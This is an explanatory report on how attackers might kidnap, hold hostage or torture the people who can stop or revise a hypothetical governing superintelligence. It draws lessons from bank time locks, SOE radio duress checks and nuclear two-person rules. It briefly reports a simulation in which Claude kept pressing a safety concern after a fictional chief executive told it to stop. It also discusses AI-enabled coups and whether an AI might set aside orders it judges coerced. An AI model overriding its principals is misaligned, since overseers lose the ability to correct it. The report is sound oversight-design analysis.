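# Kidnapping, hostage-taking and torture threats against people who can override a governing superintelligence

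## What an override is, and how a threat can capture it

A governing AI is a superintelligent system that makes or steers many of a society's decisions on people's behalf. Superintelligent means far more capable than any person or human institution at most kinds of thinking. No such system exists. Some proposals for one give a few people an override, the power to stop the system or to change its goals and rules. An override holder is anyone whose consent, code or key counts towards an override.

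An attacker who could not outwit a superintelligence could still kidnap someone whose orders it follows, take that person's children hostage, or threaten torture. Banks, intelligence services, nuclear forces and cryptocurrency owners have faced smaller versions of this problem, and have responded with secret distress codes, silent alarms, mandatory delays and rules that require several people to act together. It is much less clear whether those measures would protect an override, partly because hardly anyone has written about it.

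### Why a governing AI would have override holders

The usual reason for an override is that the makers of the system might choose the wrong goals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) complained that people who drew up moral principles for AI never wrote an "escape clause" in case the principles turned out to be mistaken. Yudkowsky's own design had an escape that no person controlled, so a kidnapper would have nobody to seize. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. If they would not want the system, it would replace itself or shut down in an orderly way. But this escape depends on the same machinery that might contain the mistake, and Yudkowsky allowed that the design might be too hard to get right.

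Other proposals rely on living people. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI whose overriding objective is to empower "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control it. (Corrigibility is a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown.) Empowering the principals is the system's main purpose, so their override extends beyond emergencies, and whoever controls them controls nearly everything the system does.

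*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the most exact description of a governing AI with an override, though it evaluates the arrangement without recommending it. A constitution limits the system to a stated domain, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and national and local governments keep all other powers. The arrangement needs periodic renewal, and human institutions can "constrain, suspend, replace, or dissolve" the system's role. The authority to override must rest with identifiable human institutions, and using it must not require abilities they lack. Both requirements seem politically right, but making the institutions identifiable also lets attackers identify their members.

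Coercion doesn't need a faulty AI. The more faithfully a system obeys its override holders, the more an attacker gains by controlling them.

### Stop orders and revision orders

An override can be a stop order, which halts a governing AI, or a revision order, which changes its goals or rules. Of Rost's four verbs, "suspend" and "dissolve" describe stops, while "constrain" and "replace" are closer to revisions. Some designs allow only a stop. *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI* discusses a design that gives the off switch to an "extrapolated person", roughly a model of how somebody would judge after learning and reflecting more.

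The two orders are worth different things to an attacker. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, suggests what an attacker could gain by capturing a revision order. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and the paper argues that advanced AI could remove that need by replacing all of them with systems loyal to one person or a small group. Such a group could seize a state and perhaps hold it indefinitely. The paper is mostly concerned with insiders, such as heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A kidnapper who forced through the right revision would gain a position like theirs. The revision could also abolish the override, and then nobody could undo the damage after the hostages were freed.

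A stop-only override is safer because a stop order can't give anyone that kind of control, but it is safer only up to a point, since people come to depend on the system. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a legislative clause that would require a developer carrying out a full shutdown to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That clause concerns AI models well short of a governing AI. If a system ran power, food distribution and medical care for a whole country, a forced stop could be sabotage on a scale that few attackers could manage by other means, and attackers could use the threat of one to extort a government.

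### Identity is not consent

A password, key or fingerprint is evidence of who is giving an order, but not of whether that person is acting freely. This is the central weakness of any override that depends on human beings, and stronger authentication doesn't fix it.

Duress means acting under a threat of harm to oneself or to someone else. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), drawing on the philosophers Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer, describes the coercion behind duress as using force, or threatening to make someone worse off, to narrow that person's options without an independent right to do so. A court that orders an override holder to sign or be fined also narrows the holder's options, but courts have a recognised right to do this. A government that threatened a holder with prison would probably claim the same right, and a machine checking a fingerprint cannot determine whether that claim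 is valid.

Security researchers distinguish two forms of coercion attack, which *Chill-Pass* (2016) sets out. An attacker can make the victim hand over the means of logging in, or can make the victim log in. There are good technical defenses against the first, such as a login that depends on a skill the user has learned but can't describe, and so can't surrender. A forced login is harder to stop because the right person is performing the right action. The system has to turn away a valid user, so it needs some sign of coercion. *Chill-Pass* suggests bodily measurements of stress as one possible sign. This would work poorly for an override, because a holder who had just discovered that a governing AI was doing terrible harm would also be under great stress, and that is when the order most needs to go through.

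Duress changes little about an overseer that others can see. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively. These are the power to affect the system, enough knowledge of the situation, fitting intentions, and self-control, which means being able to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. A father whose daughter has been kidnapped still has a working override key. He knows what the order will do, and he may care about his duties as much as before. He has lost only the freedom to act on them, which is the condition hardest to check from outside.

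A governing AI that could recognise coercion might refuse orders given under duress, but allowing it to do so would weaken the override. The override exists for cases where the AI's own judgement has gone wrong, and a faulty AI that may set aside any order it believes to be coerced can set aside the order that would have corrected it. Today's systems sometimes judge their principals' orders for themselves. In a simulation reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Anthropic's assistant Claude kept pressing a safety concern after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. An order given under duress is hard to place in this distinction because the principal is legitimate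 but the instruction is the attacker's. The paper calls designing agents that obey legitimate authority and still resist misuse an unsolved problem.

### Three kinds of pressure

An attacker can put an override holder under duress in at least three ways, and they leave very different traces.

Seizing the person who holds an override is the most visible way to capture it. The holder misses meetings and stops answering the phone, and colleagues start asking questions. The attacker has the holder's full attention but may not have much time.

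Seizing the holder's relatives leaves far less for others to notice. The holder goes to work as usual, passes every identity check and gives the order from the proper desk, while the attacker's accomplices hold the family somewhere else. Guards around the override room don't protect relatives at home. Police and banks call this tiger kidnapping when the aim is to force someone to commit a crime at work.

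A standing threat requires no captive. The attacker tells the holder what will happen to a son or a sister if a certain order is ever given, or isn't given by a certain date. Nobody disappears, so there is nothing to raise an alarm and nobody for the police to rescue. The attacker can also send the same message to many holders with little effort. But the holder can report the threat and move the family somewhere safe, and may reasonably doubt that the attacker means it. The effect of a standing threat therefore depends heavily on whether the holder believes that protection will last as long as the threat does.

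### Three aims that pull against each other

The attacker may want to force a revision, force a stop, or prevent an override. The last aim is easy to overlook. *Can't we just unplug it?* asks who the "we" would be, and points out that once a system becomes foundational, whatever a shutdown would damage is valuable to someone, who then has a reason to resist it. Someone who profits from a governing AI's mistake only needs the holders to stay silent.

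A defence built with one of these aims in mind can make another easier.

Suppose a governing AI freezes whenever someone who holds an override signals duress. The freeze keeps any forced revision from taking effect, but an attacker who wants the AI to stop need only seize a holder and let them signal duress.

If every stop order takes effect only after three days, colleagues have time to cancel a coerced one. But an attacker who wants the system to keep running also gets three more days after every genuine stop order, without threatening anybody.

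Suppose there are seven holders and any revision needs the agreement of five, but a fallback rule lets three act when the other four are out of reach. The fallback prevents a kidnapper from blocking an override by hiding people. It also means that an attacker who can keep four holders out of contact needs only three to give in, instead of five, to force a revision.

With a fixed group of holders, a voting rule that makes an order harder to force also makes it easier to block. Under threshold control, at least *k* of the *n* holders must agree before an order counts. An attacker must coerce *k* holders to force an order and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one, since that leaves only *k* − 1 people free to agree. With seven holders and a threshold of five, forcing an order takes five people and blocking one takes three. If the threshold rises to seven, forcing takes all seven and blocking takes one.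 The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so each extra person needed to force an order means one fewer needed to block it. Adding holders raises the total, but it also means more people and more families to protect.

### What evidence there is

Few sources address this case directly. Rost finds no established literature on a bounded governing role for a superintelligence, and Rost's own list of failures covers the gap in ability between the system and its overseers but not violence against the overseers. The closest treatment is *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), by Ditz, Lazar and colleagues from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and academia. They argue that human oversight gives attackers a new target, and that the attackers might include criminals seeking a ransom or hostile governments. They list coercion among the possible attacks and note that a threatened overseer's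 actions "are then steered by another agent". They call the security perspective "critically missing from research".

Ditz and colleagues' remedy for coercion is training, with procedures for escalating threats and secure channels for reporting them. This is sensible against a standing threat, when the overseer can still talk freely, but weak against tiger kidnapping, where the hostage's life may seem to depend on the overseer telling nobody. Ditz and colleagues present their measures as a minimum and a starting point, and they write about present-day AI in hospitals, public administration and infrastructure, where a single coerced overseer can do only limited harm.

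Most of the evidence therefore comes from analogies, which tend to understate the threat. A bank robber wants cash within hours, and the bank can survive the loss. An attacker seeking a revision order may want permanent control of a country, and so has reason to prepare for longer and hurt more people. A defence that robbers have beaten is thus probably too weak for an override, and even one that has stopped them may not be enough. The main exception is that a governing AI might find hostages much faster than any police force has.

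To be compared fairly, defences should be tested against the same kind of attacker. In this report, a determined attacker is one who knows how the defence works, can hold hostages for weeks, can act against several override holders at once and is willing to do harm. A defence against such an attacker can't depend on a trick staying secret, the attacker giving up after a short wait, a second signature being out of reach, or the threat being a bluff. The determined attacker does not command the governing AI, since anyone who did would have no use for hostages. A defence that only works against weaker attackers may still be worth having, since most attackers are weaker, but a society can't rely on it to keep its override safe.

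The defences that people have tried fall into four families:

- Signal: the coerced person secretly alerts someone, either with a silent alarm or with a duress code, which looks normal to an onlooker but tells the receiver that the sender is acting under threat.
- Delay: a valid order takes effect only after a fixed wait, which gives other people time to notice the coercion and cancel.
- Divide: no one person's consent is enough, so the attacker has to control several people.
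- Make compliance impossible: the victim cannot do what the attacker demands, however willing the victim becomes.

The attacker's knowledge affects these families differently. A duress code protects its user only while the attacker cannot tell it from the real one. Designers of online voting have a similar aim, which *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) describes as preventing an attacker from confirming whether a coerced voter has complied, even if the voter wishes to. Impossible compliance, by contrast, spares the victim only if the attacker knows about it beforehand and believes it. This is why it was important for robbers to know about the time lock, which not even its owner can open before a set hour.

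## 1860s to 1880s: tortured bank cashiers and the invention of the time lock

Bank robbers took to kidnapping cashiers because locks had improved. In 1865 a burglar posed as a customer and got a safe-maker's agents to explain the locks at the Concord National Bank in Massachusetts. He and a partner then made their own keys and emptied the bank. *Banks and Burglars* (1938), a newspaper history in the Lake Wakatip Mail of New Zealand, reports that alarmed bankers then demanded locks without keys, and that the combination dial was standard by 1867. With 100 numbers on the dial and four tumblers, such a lock has 100 million combinations, which would take 190 years to try at one a minute.

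Burglars watched a bank to learn which official, often the cashier, set the lock's combination. They followed him home, broke in after midnight and threatened to kill him if he didn't reveal it. If he still refused, they hurt him until he talked. People at the time called this a "masked robbery", according to *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, a collector's history of the firm that did most to end such robberies.

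### Two holders instead of one

James Sargent, the lock-maker who co-founded that firm, patented one answer in December 1868 (US patent 85,246). He put two locks on the same set of door bolts. The owner could set them so that either lock opened the door, in case one broke, or so that both had to be unlocked. With the second setting, the owner could give the two combinations to different people. The Hagley Museum, which has the patent model, quotes Sargent's reasoning that burglars "sometimes force the single holder of the combination to proceed to the bank", but a door that needs both combinations stays shut "till those two persons come together". Requiring both also kept either holder from stealing alone.

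This is threshold control with two holders. It forced robbers to capture two people instead of one, but it had the usual drawback that the bank could not open if either holder was out sick.

### Northampton, January 1876

At the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts, the cashier, John Whittelsey, knew half of the vault combination and a clerk knew the other half, according to Moffett's *True Detective Stories from the Archives of the Pinkertons* (1897). A trusted safe expert who was working for a gang of bank robbers persuaded the directors to give Whittelsey the whole combination. Moffett calls the expert Evans. *Northampton Bank Receives Ransom Note*, from Mass Moments, identifies him as William Edson of the Herring Safe Company and adds that he secretly copied the vault key while pretending to improve its fit.

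Around midnight on January 25, 1876, five masked men let themselves into Whittelsey's house and tied up or handcuffed the seven people there. Whittelsey refused to help, then gave them false numbers for both vault doors. One of the robbers wrote the numbers down and told him to repeat them. He couldn't, which revealed that he had made them up. They beat him and threatened him with revolvers for three hours. Towards four in the morning, he told them the true combination. In Moffett's account, he could bear no more, and he surrendered the keys as well. According to Mass Moments, he gave in believing that the combination was useless without a key, not knowing that the gang had a copy.

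Moffett puts the haul at about $1.25 million and Mass Moments at $1.6 million. Much of it belonged to customers who kept securities in the vault, and some lost everything they had. The robbers had also broken off the dials, so the bank had to send to New York for an expert and couldn't see what was missing until late that night.

The vault thus had a good lock that needed both a key and a combination, but it no longer had a second holder, and nothing kept the door shut at four in the morning against someone with the right key and numbers. Keeping the combination split might not have saved the bank, since five men who could hold a household of seven could perhaps have fetched a clerk too. But the gang had removed the split without violence, through one piece of professional advice.

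### A lock that nobody can open

*A brief history of the time lock industry*, by the same collector, describes an earlier lock that used a clock to hold a door shut until a set hour. Amos Holbrook installed it at a bank in Milford, Massachusetts, in 1858. It ran for eight years without trouble, but fewer than a dozen locks of his design were sold. According to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*, bankers disliked a lock that kept them out too, until a run of kidnappings in the late 1860s changed their minds.

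Sargent built his first time lock in 1873 from lock parts and two kitchen clocks. He fitted it to the vault of the First National Bank in Morrison, Illinois, on May 26, 1874, and it stayed in use there for nearly forty years, according to *The origins of the S&G time lock* by the safe dealer Safeguard Safes. The installation came twenty months before the Northampton robbery.

Sargent's *Improvement in time-locks* (1875), US patent 165,878, gives the reason for the invention in one line: "burglars can force the holders of the combination or key to unlock the door". The patent describes a door with two separate locks, one worked by a combination or key and the other by clocks. They work together as follows:

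1. A bar connected to the door's heavy bolts carries two studs. One stud rests against the combination lock and the other against the time lock. While either lock is locked, its stud can't move, and the heavy bolts can't be drawn back.
2. At closing time the banker turns the time lock's dials back from zero to the number of hours the vault should stay shut. The scale goes up to 48 hours, enough for Saturday night to Monday morning. Turning the dials back also winds the clocks, so nobody can set the lock and forget to wind it.
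3. A catch now holds the time lock's own bolt in the locked position. The banker shuts the door, throws the heavy bolts and locks the combination. The clocks are on the inner side of the door, where nobody can reach them.
4. The dials run forward through the night. When zero comes round, a pin on the dial knocks the catch away, and a spring turns the time lock's bolt until a socket lines up with its stud.
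5. The banker dials the combination. Both studs are now free to move, and the door opens.

The combination lock is still needed because, as Sargent pointed out, anyone can open a vault with only a time lock once the set hour arrives. Sargent may never have sold the exact mechanism in this patent. According to the collector's history, no surviving example is known. The model that sold in large numbers arranged the parts differently but blocked the bolts on the same principle.

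A frightened cashier can open a combination lock as easily as a willing one, but a time lock keeps the vault shut until the set hour, even if the cashier knows the combination. An earlier patent, Sargent's *Improvement in bolts for safe, vault, and other doors* (1875), describes clock locks as "beyond the control of the operator", and bankers bought them for that reason. The economist Thomas Schelling later made this kind of deliberate self-binding part of a general theory of bargaining.

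A time lock can't deter robbers who don't know about it. In 1875 a bank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, fitted one on a Tuesday, and masked robbers came for the banker, Frederick Deland, that Friday night. The gang had probably made its plans without knowing about the lock. In a letter to his uncle a few days later, quoted in the Berkshire Edge, Deland wrote that the bank "came out of it very nicely", but that for the household it was "a night of terror past describing".

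### Northfield, September 1876

The most famous appeal to a time lock was a bluff, made during a raid on the First National Bank in Northfield, Minnesota, on the afternoon of September 7, 1876. Eight men led by the James and Younger brothers attacked the bank. Five kept watch in the street while three went inside, where Joseph Heywood, the bookkeeper, was standing in for the absent cashier. The fullest account is Huntington's *Robber and Hero* (1895). Huntington plainly admired Heywood and wrote the book partly to raise money for a monument to him, but he drew on eyewitnesses and had help from both of the employees who survived.

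One robber stepped into the open vault, and Heywood tried to shut the door on him. The robbers dragged him back and ordered him to open the safe. "There is a time lock on," he answered, "and it cannot be opened now." They called him a liar. They kept demanding that he open the safe as they knocked him down with a revolver, cut his neck slightly and fired a shot beside his head.

The safe's door was closed and its bolts were in place, but nobody had turned the combination dial to lock it. Any of the robbers could have opened it by trying the handle, but none did. No time lock was holding the safe shut, whether or not the bank owned one. The other two employees said they couldn't unlock the safe, though it was already unlocked.

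Meanwhile, townspeople had armed themselves and were shooting at the robbers outside, who called to those inside to get out. The last robber to leave turned and shot Heywood through the head. According to *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the gang took $26.70 and left $15,000 in cash in the vault.

Judging by Huntington's evidence, the robbers believed only half of what Heywood told them, although the Comptroller's office, which regulates national banks, concludes that they took him at his word. They believed that the safe was locked, so nobody tried the handle, and this protected the money. They did not believe that Heywood was unable to open it, so they went on hurting him. If they had believed that too, they might have spared him. They had good reason to doubt him, because it was two in the afternoon on a business day, when a time lock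 is normally off.

A cashier who couldn't open the safe would have said the same thing, and the robbers would have had no better way to check it. When someone can't open a safe, its contents are protected whatever the attacker thinks, but the person is protected only if the attacker believes them. Even if the robbers had believed Heywood, one of them might still have killed him. The gang had given up on the safe by the time of the last shot, which Huntington calls revenge by a man who had been drinking.

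The death of John Barron at Dexter, Maine, in February 1878 raises the same doubt. Barron, treasurer of the local savings bank, was found bound, gagged and dying at the vault. *Suicide or Murder*, from the New England Historical Society, recounts a version in which he told the robbers that the vault was on a timer and would not open before morning, even with a key. They believed him, but this only made them angrier, and they beat him again, wedged him between the inner and outer doors and left. In this version, one of the robbers was Red Leary, whom Moffett lists in the gang behind the Northampton robbery.

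The story is shaky, though. Many townspeople thought Barron had killed himself over missing money, and a jury convicted two other men, who spent 13 years in prison. The Maine Historical Society records an early theory that Barron died for refusing to open the vault, with no mention of a timer. If the timer story is true, Barron's explanation came too late. A robber who learns about the timer during the robbery has already shown himself to a witness and risked prison, and he may still want something in return.

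### Did the night attacks stop?

According to the histories, the time lock worked. *Banks and Burglars* credits it with ending the torture of officials at night, and *Invention & Technology* reports that Sargent's firm sold thousands and that banks soon expected one. A time lock cost about $400, which could be as much as the safe it protected, so bankers evidently thought the danger was real.

None of these accounts gives a count of attacks before and after 1874, however, and *Banks and Burglars* appeared some sixty years later. It also oversimplifies the sequence by presenting explosives as the burglars' response to the time lock, since it describes a gang blowing open a New York bank's safe with gunpowder in 1869, five years before the lock at Morrison. It is safest to conclude that where a bank had a time lock and robbers knew it, its cashier became much less useful to them at night, and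 that robbery continued by other means. Gunmen who came in business hours, as the James gang did, didn't have to get past a time lock, and *Banks and Burglars* counts 2,200 armed hold-ups of American banks in the ten years before 1938.

### Every morning the lock opens

A time lock works only if the robbers give up before it opens. Robbers in the 1870s usually wanted to be gone by dawn, but a gang that can hold a family until the bank opens can have the door opened in the ordinary way, as later gangs did. Longer settings help only a little, because a determined attacker can hold hostages for weeks. The springs in Sargent's earliest production locks were too weak to run the 48 hours on the dial, and the firm had to tell banks to stop at 46. By 1886 the standard was 72 hours.

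Each hour added to a time lock's setting also keeps the owner out for longer, and if the clock stops, the owner may not be able to get in at all. Sargent used two clocks, either of which could release the bolt. Makers charged about $10 a year to inspect a lock and sold insurance against lock-outs for another $5. The collector who wrote the industry's history has found no documented lock-out from a properly maintained mechanical lock with two or more clocks.

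Joseph Hall's rival company sold cheaper locks with a single clock, so it needed another way to open them when the clock failed. The Hagley Museum's *Patent Model* describes an 1879 design by William Kook and Hall that let the owner disconnect the clock at any time. If the clock was still running, a second device reconnected it before anyone could work the combination, so the owner could bypass the clock only once it had stopped. Without the second device, kidnappers could again have forced owners to open the lock.

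Banks could accept time locks because they did not need to open their vaults at night. An order to revise a governing AI could perhaps also wait for set hours, but an emergency stop could not, because the harm it is meant to halt might begin while the lock was on.

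## 1942 to 1968: secret distress signals from captured agents and prisoners

A duress code can work where a time lock would be too slow. Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), founded in 1940 to organise sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe, gave its radio agents a duress code called a security check.

The check was a small deliberate feature, such as a spelling mistake in an agreed place, that the operator included in every message to show he was free. If it was missing or wrong, the Germans had either replaced him or forced him to work for them.

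SOE assumed that captured agents would talk, so it gave each of them two checks to use in messages. *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) quotes a 1949 British Foreign Office letter explaining the system. An agent could reveal his "bluff" check under interrogation, but never his "true" one. His captors would then include the bluff check in every message, and London would see that the true one was missing.

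Here the victim signalled duress by leaving out a check, which is easier to do with a guard watching than adding something, as most duress codes require. But a check can also be missing because the operator forgot it or the reception was bad.

### The radio game in the Netherlands

Huub Lauwers, an SOE radio operator, parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941, and the Germans arrested him in The Hague on March 6, 1942. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, his instructors had told him that he could work for the enemy as long as he left out his security check. That would keep him alive and let London feed the Germans false information. His true check was to put a wrong letter at the 16th position in a message, or at a multiple of 16. He told the Germans that his check was writing "stip" or "step" for "stop".

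On March 19 he sent his first message under German direction, without the true check that had been in all 17 messages he sent as a free man. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, which still received SOE's radio traffic, noticed the change and told SOE. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He postponed the next agent's departure but let a drop of supplies go ahead. The agent, Nol Baatsen, jumped on the night of March 27, and men working for the Germans were waiting for him.

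Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, wrote the messages for the captured radios. London's replies announced when and where the next agents would land, and some of those agents brought new radios and codes. The Dutch call the operation the Englandspiel, or "England game". Interrogators told each new prisoner that London had betrayed him, and supported the claim with details that earlier prisoners had let slip. Ben Ubbink revealed his security check after five days because he assumed the Germans already knew everything.

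*Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998) reports from released British files that the Germans controlled 18 radio channels to London by April 1943. The next month, an SOE memo described a finished Dutch sabotage organisation of 62 cells and about 420 men, but the organisation existed only in Giskes's messages.

London also exposed a security check that a prisoner had hidden. Han Jordaan, captured in May 1942, gave the Germans his code but not his check. When his first message under German control arrived without it, London reminded him to use it. One such reply, quoted by Lashmar and Staerck, read, "You ought to use your security checks." The Germans now knew that Jordaan was holding something back, and he had little choice but to tell them.

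Lauwers said after the war that he had also slipped the word "caught" into his messages, first in fragments and later in full. Nobody can confirm this, because the British burned the telegrams. But a later head of the Dutch section acknowledged in August 1945 that messages had arrived without their security checks.

The deception began to collapse when Ubbink and another agent, Pieter Dourlein, escaped from their prison in August 1943. They reached Switzerland in November and reported that the Germans controlled the whole network. Giskes had already warned London by radio that the two men were now German spies. SOE, which had believed radio messages from coerced agents for two years, arrested them when they arrived in England in February 1944, and they later spent several weeks in Brixton prison. On April 1, 1944, Giskes ended the deception with a mocking message on all channels.

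Becker and Becker count 51 SOE agents captured by the Germans. Lashmar and Staerck count 56 agents sent up to October 1943, of whom 43 were met by German reception parties and eight survived. The site englandspiel.eu mentions a list of 61. The totals vary because researchers differ over whom to include. The Germans killed most of the captured agents at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944.

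### Why London explained the warnings away

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, became suspicious because the Dutch agents apparently made no coding mistakes, while agents elsewhere, coding in hiding and in a hurry, did. He sent one of the Dutch agents a message so garbled that an ordinary agent could not have deciphered it. The reply suggested to him that professional German codebreakers had deciphered it. In January 1943 he reported that all or nearly all of the Dutch agents were prisoners. By Marks's account, his superior told him to discuss it with nobody. SOE went on sending agents for another four months.

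Historians disagree about why SOE ignored missing security checks. In its 1949 letter, the Foreign Office said that many messages arrived garbled, that many agents forgot their instructions, and that SOE had learned elsewhere not to treat a missing check as proof of capture. It added that officers who run secret operations are reluctant to believe that the enemy has caught their agent. These reasons are plausible, but Becker and Becker show that the Foreign Office was anxious to limit the embarrassment. Lauwers had told a Dutch parliamentary inquiry that SOE's training strongly emphasized the check.

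Gregory's 2015 thesis on SOE's facilities in Britain, *Built to Resist*, shifts some of the blame to MI6, which seems to have passed on only deciphered text and kept the raw messages that SOE needed to judge them. This doesn't explain the mistakes of spring 1942. MI6 did report Lauwers's missing check, and whoever reminded Jordaan to use his must have noticed that it was absent. Gregory is more convincing about 1943, when SOE had strong reasons to hide a disaster from its rivals. Lashmar and Staerck found that MI6 did try to use the affair to take over SOE.

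Rivalry can't be the whole explanation either, because other parts of SOE also missed signs of captured radios, as Van der Mandele points out in *The Dutch Affair Revisited* (2012). In France, according to TracesOfWar, a similar game lasted ten months although captured agents often left out their checks too. Van der Mandele suggests that psychologists would diagnose "tunnel vision".

The evidence favours a British mistake that became harder to admit the longer it lasted. Wolters (2003), in *Dossier Nordpol*, argues instead that the British knew the agents had been captured and were deliberately deceiving the Germans. No document supports this, and TracesOfWar gives good reasons to doubt it. SOE had no authority to run such deceptions, and Britain had little to gain from continuing one in which it lost 12 aircraft and 83 airmen as well as the agents.

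### Four conditions for a working signal

The Dutch disaster suggests four conditions that a duress signal has to meet:

- The sender can recall it and give it while frightened or in pain.
- The captor cannot tell it apart from normal behaviour.
- The receiver believes it.
- The receiver can act on it without exposing the sender.

Lauwers met the first two conditions, since he remembered to leave out his security check and the Germans accepted the false one. The third failed when Blizard explained the warning away. In Jordaan's case, London also broke the fourth by sending its reminder over a channel the captors were reading.

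MI6 took the same kind of signal seriously. When the Germans forced Willem van der Reyden, an MI6 agent, to transmit in early 1942, he left out his security check and MI6 broke off contact. It did so again that October, when the Germans tried to use another MI6 agent's radio. This protected other agents, but a captor can also conclude from sudden silence that the prisoner has raised the alarm or is no longer useful. Lauwers thought he had a chance of surviving only as long as the Germans found him valuable.

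A safer response is to keep replying but send nothing of value. Lauwers kept transmitting partly because he thought London was doing this. London couldn't have corrected him without the Germans finding out too, so a captive may never learn whether anyone has understood the signal.

### A blink in 1966 and a gesture in 1968

Jeremiah Denton, a United States Navy pilot, had been a prisoner in North Vietnam for ten months when his captors made him give an interview to a Japanese television reporter in May 1966. As he answered questions, he blinked "torture" in Morse code. American naval intelligence read the message, which confirmed that the North Vietnamese were torturing prisoners.

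Denton's signal met all four conditions. He already knew Morse code, so he had no new sign to remember. The television lights gave him an innocent reason to blink. He had arranged nothing with the receivers, but they were unlikely to mistake a seven-letter word for accidental blinking. They could use what they learned without telling North Vietnam how they knew. But they had no safe way to rescue him, and he remained a prisoner until 1973.

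North Korea seized the American intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* on January 23, 1968, and held its 82 surviving crew members for eleven months. The captors got a confession from the captain, Lloyd Bucher, by threatening to shoot his men in front of him. When the captors photographed the crew for propaganda, some of the men raised their middle fingers and told the guards it was a Hawaiian good luck sign.

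People at home understood the gesture at once, but the North Koreans did not learn what it meant until *Time* magazine explained it that October. They then beat the crew so badly that the men called the period "Hell Week". They released the crew on December 23.

The fourth condition failed here because the signal reached the whole American public, which couldn't respond in secret. This caused the second condition to fail too, because the gesture had fooled the captors only while they didn't know the foreign custom behind it. A signal that anyone at home can read is easy to send and believe, but any one of those people can reveal its meaning to the captor.

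### False alarms

Blizard's excuses had some basis, because free agents did forget their checks. When real duress is rare, most alarms are false even if free agents seldom forget.

Suppose that one message in 100 comes from a captured operator, that captured operators always leave out the check, and that free operators forget it 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 messages, all 100 from captured operators would raise the alarm, and so would 495 of the 9,900 from free operators. Only about one in six of London's 595 alarms would be real, and an officer who kept finding forgetful agents might well stop investigating.

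In general, let *p* be the share of messages that people send under duress, *d* the chance that a coerced sender gives the signal, and *f* the chance that a free sender gives it by accident. The chance that an alarm is real is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When duress is rare and coerced senders nearly always signal it, false alarms outnumber real ones if mistaken signals are more common than duress. If one order in 10,000 were coerced and free senders signaled duress by mistake once in 100 orders, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real one.

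By this arithmetic, London could reasonably doubt one missing check, but not keep doubting for two years. With the same assumed figures, and if slips happen independently, one missing check means a 17% chance that the operator is a prisoner. A second in a row raises the chance to 80%, and a third to 99%. A faulty radio or a misunderstood instruction could cause a whole run of missing checks, but Lauwers had just sent 17 correct messages. According to TracesOfWar, SOE investigated each missing check separately and so never looked at the pattern over time.

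London also underestimated how often the Germans captured agents. By October 1942 they had arrested the last British-sent agent still free in the Netherlands, so nearly every alarm from there was real. SOE could have found this out by testing its agents as Marks did. In its post-mortem, which Lashmar and Staerck quote, SOE criticised a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

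An override holder might give only one order in a career, leaving the receivers no earlier orders to compare it with. They would have to judge from a single signal whether the order was coerced, so the signal would have to be one that people almost never give by accident. Longer or stranger signals are less likely to be accidental, but they are also harder to remember under threat and easier for a captor to notice.

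## 1950s to 2016: how nuclear practice guards against coerced people

Orders to use nuclear weapons are at least as rare as override orders would be, and a forced one could do irreversible harm. The armed forces that keep these weapons have worried about wrong orders since the 1950s, but at first they feared madness and disloyalty more than kidnapping. In 1958 Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, warned that a single disturbed person might set off a bomb. He recommended requiring two people for critical steps, fitting weapons with coded locks, and screening everyone who handled the weapons. By the mid-1960s the United States had begun doing all three.

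### Two people who can each spot a wrong act

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. According to a 2013 Air Force instruction quoted by the website The President and the Bomb, in *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, the rule is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". This wording describes a rogue insider acting alone.

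The U.S. Air Force requires each member of the pair to know the task's safety requirements, to have finished the training, and to be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act", so someone who merely countersigns would not qualify. Giving a lone person the opportunity to tamper breaches the two-person rule, even if that person touches nothing. Missile silos enforce the rule by placing the two launch keys too far apart for one person to reach both in time, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.

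James Sargent's double bank lock also needed two people, but either could work a dial without knowing why the other had come. The nuclear rule is stronger against coercion because a free partner can recognise a wrong act and refuse to go on. It doesn't protect against an attacker who coerces both partners, as bank robbers later did with pairs of key holders. It also has an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people's safety or the security of a weapon. The exception is hard to avoid, since a crew can't wait for a second person while a fire spreads, but it makes the rule least protective in those emergencies.

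### Locks whose codes are somewhere else

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. Later models disable themselves after a few wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. Visitors from Congress had seen American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. The locks were mainly a defence against outsiders who got hold of a weapon without permission, though they also stop a rogue crew.

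Coded locks on nuclear weapons also work when the crew is coerced. The soldiers guarding a bomb don't know its code, which higher command sends only with an order to use the weapon. An attacker who tortures them still can't arm it, just as a robber can't open a time lock by torturing the cashier. But unlike with a time lock, some people do know the code. The lock moves the danger from many soldiers in the field to a few people at headquarters, who are easier to guard but worth far more to an attacker.

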